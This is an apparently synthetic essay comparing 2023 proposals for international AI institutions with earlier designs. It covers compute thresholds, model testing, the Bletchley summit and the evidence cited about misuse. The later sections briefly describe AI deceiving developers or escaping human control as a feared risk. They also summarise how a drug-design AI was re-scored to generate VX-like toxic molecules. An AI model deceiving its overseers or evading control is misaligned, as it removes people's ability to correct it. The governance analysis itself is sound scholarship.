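# What the 2023 Proposals for International AI Institutions Added to Earlier Scholarship

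## The 2023 proposals and the terms they use

In 2023 scholars, AI companies and governments published many proposals for international bodies to govern advanced artificial intelligence (AI). People had been designing such bodies for years, often modeling them on the agencies that oversee nuclear power, aviation or climate science. The 2023 proposals stood out for several more specific ideas. They focused on the most capable models, which they called "frontier AI". They called for tests of models before release, legal thresholds based on how much computation was used to train a model, and government technical institutes that could run the tests. They also called for commitments from AI companies as well as states. Some of these ideas were responses to the newly discovered abilities of large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, while others were older ideas under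 new names. Telling them apart requires knowing a few terms and who proposed what, and when.

### Basic terms

The models at issue consist of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how the model responds to an input. In a training run, the developer's computers start with arbitrary values and adjust them repeatedly, using a large body of data, until the outputs improve. For the largest models, this takes thousands of specialised chips and lasts weeks or months. Running the finished model takes far less hardware than training it, so many more people can use a model, or misuse a stolen copy, than could build one. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) makes this part of its case for international rules.

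A foundation model learns from broad data, and developers can then adapt it to many different tasks. The model behind ChatGPT is a foundation model, but a program that only reads X-rays is not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a closely related term, "general-purpose AI," for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Trager and colleagues count three essential inputs to AI (algorithms, data and compute) and think compute may be the easiest to control internationally, which makes it appealing to regulators. Unlike an algorithm, which anyone can copy, a chip can be in only one data centre at a time.

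An evaluation is a structured test of what a model does or can do. Testers might check whether a chatbot will explain how to carry out a terrorist attack. Some evaluations require only sending the model inputs and reading its outputs, while others require access to its internal workings, which companies guard closely.

Deployment is the release of a model for use. The developer may build the model into a product, let customers send it requests over the internet, or publish its weights for anyone to download. The timing of a test matters partly because a developer can switch off a product but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

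### The calls of spring 2023

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made AI regulation front-page news, and within months prominent people were calling for a global agency. In April 2023 *The Economist* published *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel, a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford. They proposed a neutral, non-profit International Agency for AI, with "guidance and buy-in" from governments, large technology companies, academia and society at large.

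They worried mostly about systems already in use. The *Economist* article discusses chatbots that invent accusations against real people, employers who might ask ChatGPT to judge a job candidate, and large amounts of misinformation. The agency would convene experts on such problems and build technical tools, for example to measure how much misinformation is circulating and how much of it comes from AI. Marcus and Reuel left open whether its powers should resemble those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has inspection rights, or the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a softer model in which countries make their own laws and take advice from a global body. No government backed the plan. About two weeks later, in *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together*, Marcus was still gathering collaborators and asking philanthropists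 for help.

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a short post of 22 May by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, has a narrower target. It concerns systems far more capable than even artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. The three wrote that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for such work, covering "any effort above a certain capability (or resources like compute) threshold". This body could "inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards", restrict deployment and impose levels of security. They thought tracking compute and energy use might make this workable.

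Companies would first adopt parts of the future regime voluntarily, individual countries would follow, and the agency would come last. The post also suggests that the leading developers could coordinate through a joint project that major governments would set up, or through a collective agreement to cap how fast AI capability grows each year. It gives no figure for the threshold and does not say which states would belong to the agency or what would happen to one that refused inspection.

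OpenAI's post would exempt models below "a significant capability threshold" from licences and audits. It compares the risks of the AI then on the market to those of other internet technologies, so the threshold would have been above everything OpenAI was selling. This would have been convenient for the company, but it is also consistent with a real concern about existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, which the post asks the agency to focus on.

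Soon afterwards the United Nations Secretary-General, António Guterres, supported the idea of an IAEA for AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In June the British government announced that it would host a global summit on AI safety.

### Two detailed designs

Neither of the spring calls said much about how an agency would work. Two longer papers did so that summer.

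*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) appeared in July. Its eleven authors included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as university scholars of international relations. They thank participants in seminars in September 2022 and June 2023 for discussing early work, so at least some of the thinking predates ChatGPT. The paper begins by listing eight functions that an international body might perform, from supporting safety research to controlling inputs such as chips. It finds that existing organisations perform only a few of them, and sorts the eight functions into four model institutions.

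| Institution | What it would do | For whom, or to whom | Means of enforcement | Precedents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Assess the evidence on opportunities and risks; build expert consensus | Policymakers and the public | None | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help states adopt them, possibly monitor compliance | States, and through them developers | Monitoring; access to AI or computing power only for participants; import restrictions | ICAO, IAEA, Financial Action Task Force (FATF) |
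| Frontier AI Collaborative | Acquire or develop advanced AI and distribute it | Underserved societies and member states | Access to its technology as a reward for joining a governance regime | Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance; the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank |
| AI Safety Project | Carry out technical safety research on a large scale | Researchers, and developers who use the results | None; it would need developers' consent to study their models | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory; the fusion project ITER |

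Only the Governance Organization resembles a regulator, and Ho and colleagues leave open how intrusive its monitoring would be. In the mildest version, states would report on their own compliance, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. A more intrusive body would check whether each country has adopted and enforces good rules, as do the ICAO and the FATF, which sets standards against money laundering. The most intrusive version would detect and inspect large data centres, partly on the model of nuclear safeguards. It is harder to get states to agree to more intrusive monitoring.

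The paper acknowledges weaknesses in its proposals. Research on the risks of advanced AI was thin compared with the mature science available to the IPCC, where 234 scientists from 66 states had written a recent assessment based on 14,000 papers. A Commission would also be exposed to political pressure. Standards take years to write, while models that counted as "frontier" a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. A Collaborative that spread useful AI might also spread dangerous AI. A Safety Project might pull researchers away from the companies building the risky systems, and those companies would have commercial reasons to withhold their models. The paper is better read as a set of options than as a plan, since Ho and colleagues do not claim that their grouping is the best one, or even that the functions need new organisations. *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*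 (Ho, 2023), a summary for DeepMind's website, adds that AI will be unlike aviation, particle physics or nuclear technology, so the precedents can only be a start.

In August, Trager and colleagues developed one option from that map in detail. Three of the twelve authors, Robert Trager, Allison Carnegie and Lewis Ho, had also co-written the July paper. Their proposed International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify jurisdictions, meaning states and their regulatory systems, and leave national authorities to police companies. To be certified, a state would have to write the IAIO's minimum standards into its law and show that it can enforce them.

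Trade restrictions would put pressure on states to join. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified places, and could also refuse to export specialised chips to those places. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could start the scheme, and that the rest would join to avoid being excluded from their markets.

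In a stronger version, a state would have to adopt these trade bans to be certified. This is meant to solve an old problem with treaties. Punishing a rule-breaker hurts the state that does it and benefits everyone else, so each state prefers to leave the job to others. If every member's law already includes the ban, punishment happens by default, and states that want leniency have to organise to get it. The arrangement would be fragile, though, because if one large market left, others might follow.

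Trager and colleagues also sketch what the standards might require of a certified state, namely licences of three sorts:

- for developing and deploying frontier models above a compute threshold, with 10²⁴ FLOP as the example;
- for firms that train models with more than a set amount of compute;
- for data centres above a certain size, with 1,000 advanced chips as the example.

A licensed data centre could not supply computing power to unlicensed AI firms and would have to report customers who train frontier models. The two example figures are consistent with each other, since a thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would perform 10²⁴ operations in about 29 days.

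The scheme covers only civilian AI, because private firms were doing most of the leading work and the authors expected arms control to be slow. National regulators carry out inspections, partly to keep trade secrets out of an international office where rival states might obtain them. Small states without a capable regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor their firms.

The paper cites aviation and finance as evidence that such a system can work. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded the ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. The share of countries in compliance with the FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Neither figure shows how much the organisation itself achieved. Aircraft improved enormously over those 75 years, and, as Trager and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, a country can comply with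 the FATF's recommendations while money laundering goes on. The comparison with nuclear power is also imperfect, because the nuclear-armed states shared an interest in keeping the bomb from everyone else, whereas the leading AI powers are competing with each other, and some might treat an inspection system as a chance to learn a rival's secrets.

The authors wanted a global summit to start the process and an agreed structure within six months of it.

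### The Bletchley summit and after

Governments had meanwhile taken steps of their own. According to the Carnegie Endowment's chronology, the Biden administration agreed voluntary safeguards with seven AI companies in July. The chronology then lists three measures in October: a US executive order on AI, a Global AI Governance Initiative from China, and guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers from the G7 group of rich democracies.

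The summit took place at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the British government published. The declaration identifies particular safety risks at the "frontier" of AI and sets an agenda of shared scientific work and national policies, including tools for safety testing, but it creates no organisation. It repeatedly refers to "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives" when discussing how states should cooperate.

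The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records more concrete results. Britain launched an AI Safety Institute, and a smaller group of governments and companies backed state-led testing of new models before release. The countries present also supported a "State of the Science" report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of Ho's co-authors. Participants left bolder suggestions for later summits. Some wanted a legal footing for the voluntary commitments, or a rule that certain models be treated as dangerous until proven safe. Others wanted governments to test models early in training instead of waiting until training ends.

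Bengio's report has continued, with a new edition in February 2026 (Bengio 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). That edition drew on more than 100 experts and had an advisory panel to which 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated a member. The report does much of what Ho and colleagues intended a Commission on Frontier AI to do, and it needed no treaty. The IAIO proposal has not had similar success. By March 2024 the Carnegie Endowment judged that the search for a single institution had faded, and expected a "regime complex" instead, meaning a set of overlapping bodies with no one in charge.

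### Who proposed what, and what counts as new

Discussions of "the 2023 proposals" often group together three kinds of document. Designs for international bodies set out what an organisation would do and what powers it would have. Ho and colleagues and Trager and colleagues wrote the most detailed designs, and Marcus and Reuel wrote a sketch. Papers on domestic regulation cover what a single government should require of developers. The most relevant here is *Frontier AI Regulation*, which Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors published in July 2023. Announcements, such as the US voluntary safeguards and the Bletchley outcomes, commit a government or company to some action of its own. OpenAI's post does not fit neatly into one category, because it sketches an international agency but comes from a company with a stake in the result.

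The distinction matters because the international designs borrowed heavily, and anyone who compared only the designs for international bodies from before and after 2023 would credit their authors with other people's inventions. Trager and colleagues took their definition of frontier AI from Anderljung's paper. Ho and colleagues cite the same paper for the idea that developers should report or register their training runs, and five people co-wrote both papers. The British institute came from a government announcement, and Ho and colleagues mention its forerunner, the Foundation Model Taskforce, only as a possible starting point for multilateral research.

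The term "new" also needs care, because an idea can be new at three levels. It may be new to proposals for international institutions, even if papers on national AI policy had already discussed it at length. It may be new to all writing on AI governance, national or international. In very few cases, it is new to the regulation of any technology, with no counterpart in the rules for medicines, aircraft or reactors.

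The Commission on Frontier AI proposed by Ho and colleagues shows how the levels work. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos covering 49 proposals for new AI bodies, traces the same design back to 2018, when France and Canada envisaged an Intergovernmental Panel on AI modelled on the IPCC. Researchers soon suggested full assessments every three years, with quick special reports in between. In August 2023, the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman also proposed a scientific body on the IPCC model in *The AI power paradox*. An expert panel on AI was therefore not new in 2023, even among proposals for international institutions, and because the IPCC already existed, the design was not new to technology regulation in general either. Ho and colleagues changed the panel's subject from AI as a whole to its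 most advanced systems, and that change has to be put to the three tests separately.

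## What international proposals contained before 2023

By 2023 scholars had been designing international bodies for AI for about ten years. Five questions make their designs easy to compare with each other and with the later ones:

- What would the body regulate?
- What would trigger a rule? In other words, what fact about a system or project would bring it under the body's authority?
- Who would inspect, and with what technical means?
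- Who would belong?
- What harm did the designers fear?

International proposals before 2023 usually specified the dangers they were meant to address and the intended members. They gave much less detail on what would trigger action, or on how an inspector would tell a dangerous system from a harmless one.

### Eight years of designs

The oldest of these designs appears in Wilson's *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* (2013), which proposed one treaty for bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI because Wilson expected the three fields to merge. A body of experts with powers like those of the US Environmental Protection Agency would run the treaty. It could issue permits, ban technologies and set safety rules for laboratories. Most of Wilson's examples involve viruses because he thought that only bioengineering posed an immediate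 risk of global catastrophe and that AI would do so later.

Two very different designs followed in 2018. In one, the legal scholar Olivia Erdélyi and the computer scientist Judy Goldsmith proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organization, a forum for discussion that would issue non-binding recommendations and standards. Its name is almost the same as that of the certifying body that Trager and colleagues designed in 2023. In a longer version of the paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution* (2020), Erdélyi and Goldsmith explain why they wanted such a weak body. They thought strong oversight would probably become indispensable, since states would be tempted to cheat, but AI was too new and governments too divided for a binding agreement. An informal body could start at once and become more formal later, as an informal arrangement on trade had grown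 into the World Trade Organization. By 2020 several other forums had appeared, including an AI observatory at the OECD, and they thought one of these might do the job instead.

Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Beyond MAD?*, feared an arms race to build AGI. They preferred that a special UN agency build the world's only AGI as a joint project, much as rival countries had built the International Space Station. For a world not ready to cooperate that closely, they proposed a watchdog with jurisdiction in every country. It would track the AGI programmes of states and companies, and could "unilaterally terminate or freeze" any that broke a treaty on safe development. They admitted that the watchdog was less likely than the joint project, because it is easier to bring people together to do something than to set up a group that tells everyone else what not to do.

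*International AI Institutions*, the survey by Maas and Villalobos, briefly describes three more designs from 2019. Nindler proposed an International Enforcement Agency that would draft safety protocols for AI research. The UN Security Council could back it with military force in extreme cases. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, by Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, discussed a UN-backed control agency that would be, as quoted in the survey, "functionally equivalent to a world government designed specifically to contain AI". Luke Kemp and colleagues made milder proposals in a submission to a UN panel on digital cooperation. They suggested the expert panel described earlier, a coordinator for international AI law, and a UN research organisation that would build AI in the public interest.

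In 2020 Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Kemp asked whether AI governance should have a central organisation. They found that one body would have more political weight than many and would duplicate less work, but that it might be slow and brittle, and that strict rules would discourage states from joining. The five questions do not apply to their work because they compared ways of organising governance and did not design a regulator.

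The last major design before ChatGPT was the legal scholar Simon Chesterman's "hypothetical" International Artificial Intelligence Agency, modeled on the IAEA and sketched in *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (2021). Chesterman considered comprehensive global regulation of AI unrealistic and probably undesirable, so his agency would enforce a few "red lines" and leave the rest to states and industry.

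| Design | What it regulates | What triggers a rule | Who inspects, and how | Members | Harm feared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, 2013 | Bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI | Experts find "reasonable grounds for concern" | International authorities check the records of registered laboratories | States, with experts as regulators | Global catastrophe, human extinction |
| Erdélyi and Goldsmith, first version 2018 | AI in general, by voluntary standards | None | Nobody at first | Governments, industry and academia | Bias, loss of privacy, autonomous weapons, an AI race |
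| Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy, 2018 | AGI programmes | Breach of an AGI treaty; no technical test | A global watchdog, helped by national intelligence services | All UN members | An AGI arms race; AGI built by rogue groups |
| Nindler, 2019 | AI research and development | None described | An agency modelled partly on nuclear inspection | States that join a treaty | Unsafe research, military use |
| Turchin and colleagues, 2019 | AGI | None described | A UN-backed agency; no technical means described | In effect, the whole world | Dangerous AI anywhere on Earth |
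| Kemp and colleagues, 2019 | Nothing directly | Not applicable | Nobody, though a panel would track progress in AI | The UN and its members | Issues that existing efforts neglect |
| Chesterman, 2021 | Autonomous weapons, uncontrollable AI, untraceable AI | A "real risk" that a system is uncontrollable; no identifiable owner | Mainly states; the agency shares information and helps trace rogue systems | States, with a role for industry, academics and activists | Weaponised AI, loss of human control |

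The rows for Nindler, Turchin and colleagues, and Kemp and colleagues are based on the survey, which gives each design a few sentences. In these rows, "none described" means only that the survey doesn't describe any, and the original papers may contain details it left out.

### What would bring a system under the rules

A good trigger is one that a developer and a regulator can both check before any harm occurs. A rule for lorries above a certain weight meets this test, because the owner can weigh the lorry. None of the seven designs in the table has a trigger of this kind. Recent treaty proposals for AI try to use similar triggers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes rigorous oversight of development above a compute threshold, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would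 restrict the scale of training.

Not specifying which AI systems are covered hardly matters for two of the proposals. Erdélyi and Goldsmith wanted an organisation that gave advice, which can cover AI in general. The bodies that Kemp and colleagues suggested would have studied AI, built it or coordinated the law on it. The gap is more serious in the designs that include enforcement, because an agency that can shut down projects needs to know which ones to shut down.

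Of these proposals, Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy's would have given its watchdog the strongest powers but defined what it should police most vaguely. They do not explain what separates an AGI programme from ordinary machine-learning research. They name Google DeepMind, OpenAI and a smaller company, Vicarious, as firms extending what AI could do. But no one had built AGI, so the watchdog could not have compared a suspicious project with a known example. It might have relied on what developers said they were trying to build, but then a company could have escaped the rules by describing its goal differently.

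Nindler's proposed agency, which borrows from nuclear law, has a similar problem. *International AI Institutions* quotes its mission as "to accelerate and enlarge the contribution of artificial intelligence to peace, health and prosperity". The IAEA's statute uses the same words, with "atomic energy" in place of "artificial intelligence". Both texts also forbid help for military purposes. The IAEA can enforce this ban because nuclear bombs require particular materials that inspectors can count and trace, but the adapted wording does not give Nindler's agency an equivalent material to track.

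Wilson came closer, because he set out a procedure. Experts would first review the available data on a technology. If they found "reasonable grounds for concern" that its risk was higher than the acceptable level, every member state would have to regulate the technology or prohibit it until further research. Its developers could then try to rebut the finding. Wilson took the phrase "reasonable grounds for concern" from a European Commission document of 2000. His example of a technology is a swarm of tiny robots that search for oil underground.

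He added a rule for risks whose probability nobody can estimate, as he thought was often the case with emerging technologies. The experts could look at the worst case and require any precaution that was cheap enough, however unlikely the disaster. For AI, he suggested a failsafe mechanism in any superintelligent system that controlled weapons. States could overrule the experts by a majority or two-thirds vote.

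Wilson's proposed treaty sets out a procedure for creating triggers but doesn't specify any. A developer reading it could not have worked out whether a new AI system was covered, and would have had to wait for the experts to decide. But the procedure does settle who decides and who has to prove what. When participants at Bletchley suggested treating certain AI models as dangerous until proven safe, they were applying a burden of proof that Wilson had included in an international proposal ten years earlier.

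Wilson also wanted laboratories to register internationally if their research met "a certain threshold of danger". They would give notice before carrying out regulated activities and open their records to inspectors. The 2023 idea that developers should report large training runs has much the same structure. Wilson did not have a unit of measurement, and he left it to the experts to define the threshold.

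Chesterman's main red line would forbid autonomous weapons without meaningful human control and, more broadly, AI with "a real risk of being uncontrollable or uncontainable". This criterion, a property of the system itself, is narrower than "AI research" and closer to what people fear, but he offered no test for it. He saw no immediate danger from uncontrollable AI. He expected states at most to accept the principle of human control, review progress towards general AI from time to time, and consider at each review whether to limit further research.

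Another of Chesterman's red lines, which is easier to apply, would require states to stop anyone from deploying an AI system that cannot be traced to an owner, operator or manufacturer. He compared this to the transponders that identify aircraft, and suggested that AI systems could announce themselves or carry a digital signature in their code. An official could check for a signature without knowing what the system can do. This rule is the easiest to check in any of these designs, but it concerns who is responsible for a system, so it would treat a harmless chatbot and a dangerous one alike.

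Chesterman also considered a public register of AI systems. Helsinki and Amsterdam had introduced such registers in 2020 for the systems they used, but he rejected the idea on a larger scale because it might require registering every computer program. That objection holds only if there is no way to pick out the few programs that matter. Compute thresholds later offered a way, though they may not pick out the right programs.

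### What an inspector would look for

Wilson's treaty has the most concrete technical measures, but they are for biology. He repeated a proposal by the Harvard biologist George Church to license the machines that make DNA, fit them with electronic locators, and program them to refuse dangerous sequences. Laboratories with the most dangerous engineered germs would have to meet the highest biosafety standard. The measures that could apply to AI are more ordinary: secure buildings, good firewalls, and regular inspections. Biologists who wanted to build a virus needed a DNA synthesiser, or a company that owned one, which gave a regulator something specific to control. Wilson named no such machine for AI, though his experts could have added one to the list of devices to register and trace. Specialised chips would have been an obvious candidate once people saw how much AI depended on them, as Tim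 Hwang was pointing out by 2018.

Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy suggested that the watchdog draw on its member states' cybersecurity systems and intelligence services. This might have helped it find secret projects, but would not have helped it decide what to examine there. In discussing joint development, they also addressed an earlier mathematical model of a race between AI teams, in which the danger could grow when teams knew more about each other's work. They replied that this would apply only if countries were seeking dominance over one another. But they wanted a watchdog for that very situation, so an agency that tracked everyone's progress would have had to be careful about sharing what it learned.

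Chesterman's technical measures apply mostly after something has gone wrong. The agency would need a forensic capability to find out who was behind a "rogue" system, which he called a "challenging — perhaps impossible — task". It would also collect information about such systems, as the IAEA has done for stray nuclear material since 1995, and coordinate the response to an emergency. He doubted that governments would report their own accidents quickly, and pointed to Moscow's initial silence after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. States adopted a treaty on early notification after that disaster, and Chesterman thought they would probably do the same with AI, accepting a duty to report soon after the first true emergency if they had not already done so.

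The IAEA, the model for the proposed agency, was itself modest, with about 2,500 staff and a budget of $700 million. It depends on its members to cooperate and, in the worst cases, on the Security Council. A new agency for AI would have started with fewer experts and a harder technical problem. With these difficulties in mind, Erdélyi and Goldsmith warned that violations would be hard to detect and that weaker countries would probably lack the skill to keep up with the technology.

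As far as the papers and the survey show, none of the seven designs has inspectors put questions to an AI system and study the answers. Some lawyers had suggested pre-market approval for algorithms in national law, but checking software before its release had not become part of the standard design for an international agency.

### Who would belong

The proposals differed less on membership than on powers. Almost all of them centred on states, and they disagreed mainly about how many to include. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy wanted every UN member to ratify their treaty. Wilson also wanted a global treaty, because a scientist who faced a ban at home could move to a country without one. He cited an American physicist who had threatened to do his human cloning in Mexico or Japan if the United States banned it. Chesterman had doubts about the smaller groups that governments were forming. He thought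 the Global Partnership on AI, the successor to a French and Canadian plan for an expert panel, owed more to a wish to exclude China than to a concern for efficient management.

Companies appear in several designs, usually as advisers or as the object of regulation. Erdélyi and Goldsmith included them most fully, proposing an organisation that would unite officials, firms and academics from the beginning. Chesterman also wanted industry to have a part in his agency, but insisted that a body with "teeth" must rest on the public authority of states. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy considered whether AI companies could form their own safety consortium and pointed out that one already existed, the Partnership on AI. They judged it insufficient because AGI might emerge in several parts of the world at once, and not every developer would accept a consortium's rules.

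### Why the gaps made sense in 2018

The state of AI in 2018 helps explain these omissions. AI was then a large collection of separate programs, each of which did one kind of job. Erdélyi and Goldsmith list self-driving cars, tools for medical diagnosis, product recommendations, surveillance, fraud detection and software that helps judges pass sentence. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy mention AlphaGo, which had beaten the world's best Go players, and a program that flew simulated fighter aircraft. Testing the medical tool would have helped a health regulator but revealed nothing about the sentencing software or the flight program, so an international body for AI would have had no single system to test and no single danger to test for.

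AGI might have given such a body a narrower subject, but it did not exist, and nobody knew what it would take to build. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy placed its power "firmly in the realm of speculative fiction". They thought that individuals or small groups might be able to build it, and compared the possible result to WannaCry, malicious software that had disrupted computers around the world in 2017. They acknowledged that such groups might lack the resources, but considered it unwise to count on this. If individuals can build AGI, a rule that covers only large projects will miss them, and the body will have to monitor everyone. A threshold based on size makes sense only if the most dangerous systems are expected to be among the largest.

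This explanation works better for 2018 than for 2021. When Chesterman presented his paper in March 2021, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had been available to selected users for months. It could write essays, translate and produce simple computer code, so a tester could have questioned it on many subjects. Yet Chesterman's examples of software that had escaped control are computer viruses, and his main analogy is the bomb. The existence of such a system had not yet changed how people who designed international agencies pictured the problem. A few researchers closer to the technology adapted sooner. Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark argued in the same year that governments should build up their own ability to measure AI systems.

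Lawyers also had a professional reason to leave details undefined. The founding text of an international organisation often sets out aims and powers, and the technical rules come later. The IAEA developed this way. Critics of the nuclear analogy whom *International AI Institutions* cites point out that the agency opened in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, took a leading role against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968 and gained stronger powers of verification only in 1997. They meant this as a warning that AI governance could not take forty years to develop. It also shows that Wilson was following normal practice when he left experts to define his "threshold of danger", and OpenAI likewise left its own threshold undefined in 2023.

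### A check against 49 proposals

Seven designs are a small sample, and they lean towards enforcement. In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos sort a wider set of 49 proposals by what each body would do: build scientific consensus, build political consensus, coordinate policy, enforce restrictions, respond to emergencies, carry out joint research, or share the benefits of AI. Many of the older proposals have little to do with enforcement. Jacob Turner proposed an academy to train people in AI law. Philipp Slusallek wanted an open "CERN for AI", whose partners would freely share data and knowledge. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended a coalition to promote democratic norms for new technologies and counter their misuse by authoritarian governments.

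The older proposals in the survey that include control tend, like the seven, to leave unclear what would be controlled. Daniel Dewey discussed a joint international project with a monopoly on "hazardous" AI development, inspired by the failed American plan of 1946 to put atomic energy under one international authority. He also discussed a convention that would ban or strictly regulate "certain kinds of AI development". Both ideas depend on what counts as hazardous and which kinds are meant. Dewey's own doubt was that the monopoly might be politically impossible.

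The three entries that specify something measurable all date from 2023. The campaign group PauseAI wanted an international agency to approve training runs above a certain size. Andrea Miotti proposed a worldwide moratorium on systems above a compute threshold, with a single secure facility for the most advanced work. Avital Balwit briefly discussed an international registry of advanced chips. Their shared date suggests that the seven designs were typical of their time rather than an unlucky selection.

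Maas and Villalobos, however, classify proposals by function and do not record whether each has a trigger or a method of inspection, so the exceptions cannot be counted from their survey. They conclude that most proposals are "vague" and leave out the specific features an institution would need, but this conclusion covers the 2023 proposals as well as the earlier ones, so it is not evidence that the later proposals were more precise.

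The survey also deliberately limits itself to new international institutions. It mentions only in passing the plans to extend existing ones, to write treaties without an organisation, or to regulate AI through national law. It can therefore help to show that an idea was new to proposals for international institutions, but not that it was new to AI governance. For example, Hwang's work on computing power and Whittlestone and Clark's on government monitoring would not count among the 49, because neither was a design for a new international body.

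## From the risk of AGI to the misuse of general-purpose models

The 2023 authors also worried about different harms. Earlier authors who feared a catastrophe usually had in mind a future AGI or an arms race to build one, while others were concerned with bias, privacy or autonomous weapons. Ho and colleagues started with the more immediate risk that someone would use an existing or forthcoming model to make a weapon or attack a computer network.

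### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, for example by asking a chatbot how to make a nerve agent. In an accident, a system causes harm that nobody intended, such as by giving a patient dangerous medical advice. In the more extreme case of loss of control, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and people cannot regain it or can do so only by making enormous sacrifices.

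The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats loss of control as a kind of malfunction, because the usual fear is that a system will pursue goals its developers never meant to give it. But loss of control could also involve misuse, if a person ordered a system to escape control. An arms race is more a cause of these harms than a separate kind, since competitors in a hurry may skip precautions against any of them.

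The distinction matters because a precaution against one danger may be useless against another. A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents hinders a terrorist, but it does not stop a model from deceiving its developer.

Earlier designs also addressed misuse, though of AI that did not exist yet. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy feared that a rogue group might build AGI, and Wilson wrote at length about engineered viruses.

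### What the 2023 papers put first

When Ho and colleagues explain why states should manage AI risks together, they start with what "AI systems today" can do, such as inventing dangerous chemicals, solving basic problems in synthetic biology, and writing malicious software that keeps changing its form. They then discuss disinformation, followed by accidents, which they expect to grow more serious as people use AI where errors could have global consequences. They discuss rivalry between states last, saying it "may eventually" require international agreements.

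Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, give four examples of dangerous capabilities. Three are forms of misuse: helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, and carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks. The fourth is evading human control through deception. They acknowledge that the models then in use did not yet appear this dangerous, but they write that the chemical and biological weapons capabilities "are starting to emerge" and cite two experiments.

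### The toxic-molecule experiment

The first experiment began when Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to give a conference talk on how people could misuse drug-discovery AI. The company's chief executive, Sean Ekins, and three co-authors published the results in March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT.

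Ekins reproduces their account in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. The company's program, MegaSyn, generates new molecules and uses other machine-learning models to score them. Normally a molecule gains points for acting on a chosen target in the body and loses points for predicted toxicity. The researchers changed the scoring so that predicted toxicity also earned points. They trained the program mainly on drug-like molecules from a public database and steered it towards compounds like VX, a nerve agent that can kill a person at a dose of 6 to 10 milligrams. In less than six hours, running on the company's own server, it produced 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. These included VX itself, other known chemical weapons, and new molecules with even higher predicted toxicity.

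Nobody made or tested the new molecules. The experiment showed how easily someone could use a drug-design program to design poisons, but not that the poisons would work. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, makes the same distinction. An attacker would still have to make the substance and handle it safely. In *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*, the security scholar Margaret Kosal calls this difficult for known chemicals and harder for new ones, whose properties nobody has studied. She thinks such tools might help an extremely motivated actor, such as a sophisticated state programme. Other actors who cannot make known poisons would gain little from designs for new ones.

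The experiment is even weaker evidence about language models. MegaSyn only designs molecules, so it could not have guided a beginner through making one. Anderljung and colleagues exclude narrow models like this from their definition of frontier AI and suggest more targeted rules for them. Their evidence for regulating general-purpose models therefore includes a system that their proposal would not cover.

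It was still influential. The researchers briefed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. Ekins also lists a talk that June to the Australia Group, in which governments coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons.

### The chemistry agent

The second experiment did use language models. *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, 2023) describes an agent, a program that lets a language model take actions, built around OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One component planned the work, while others searched the web, read equipment manuals, ran calculations and sent instructions to laboratory machines. The paper is dated 11 April 2023, four weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4.

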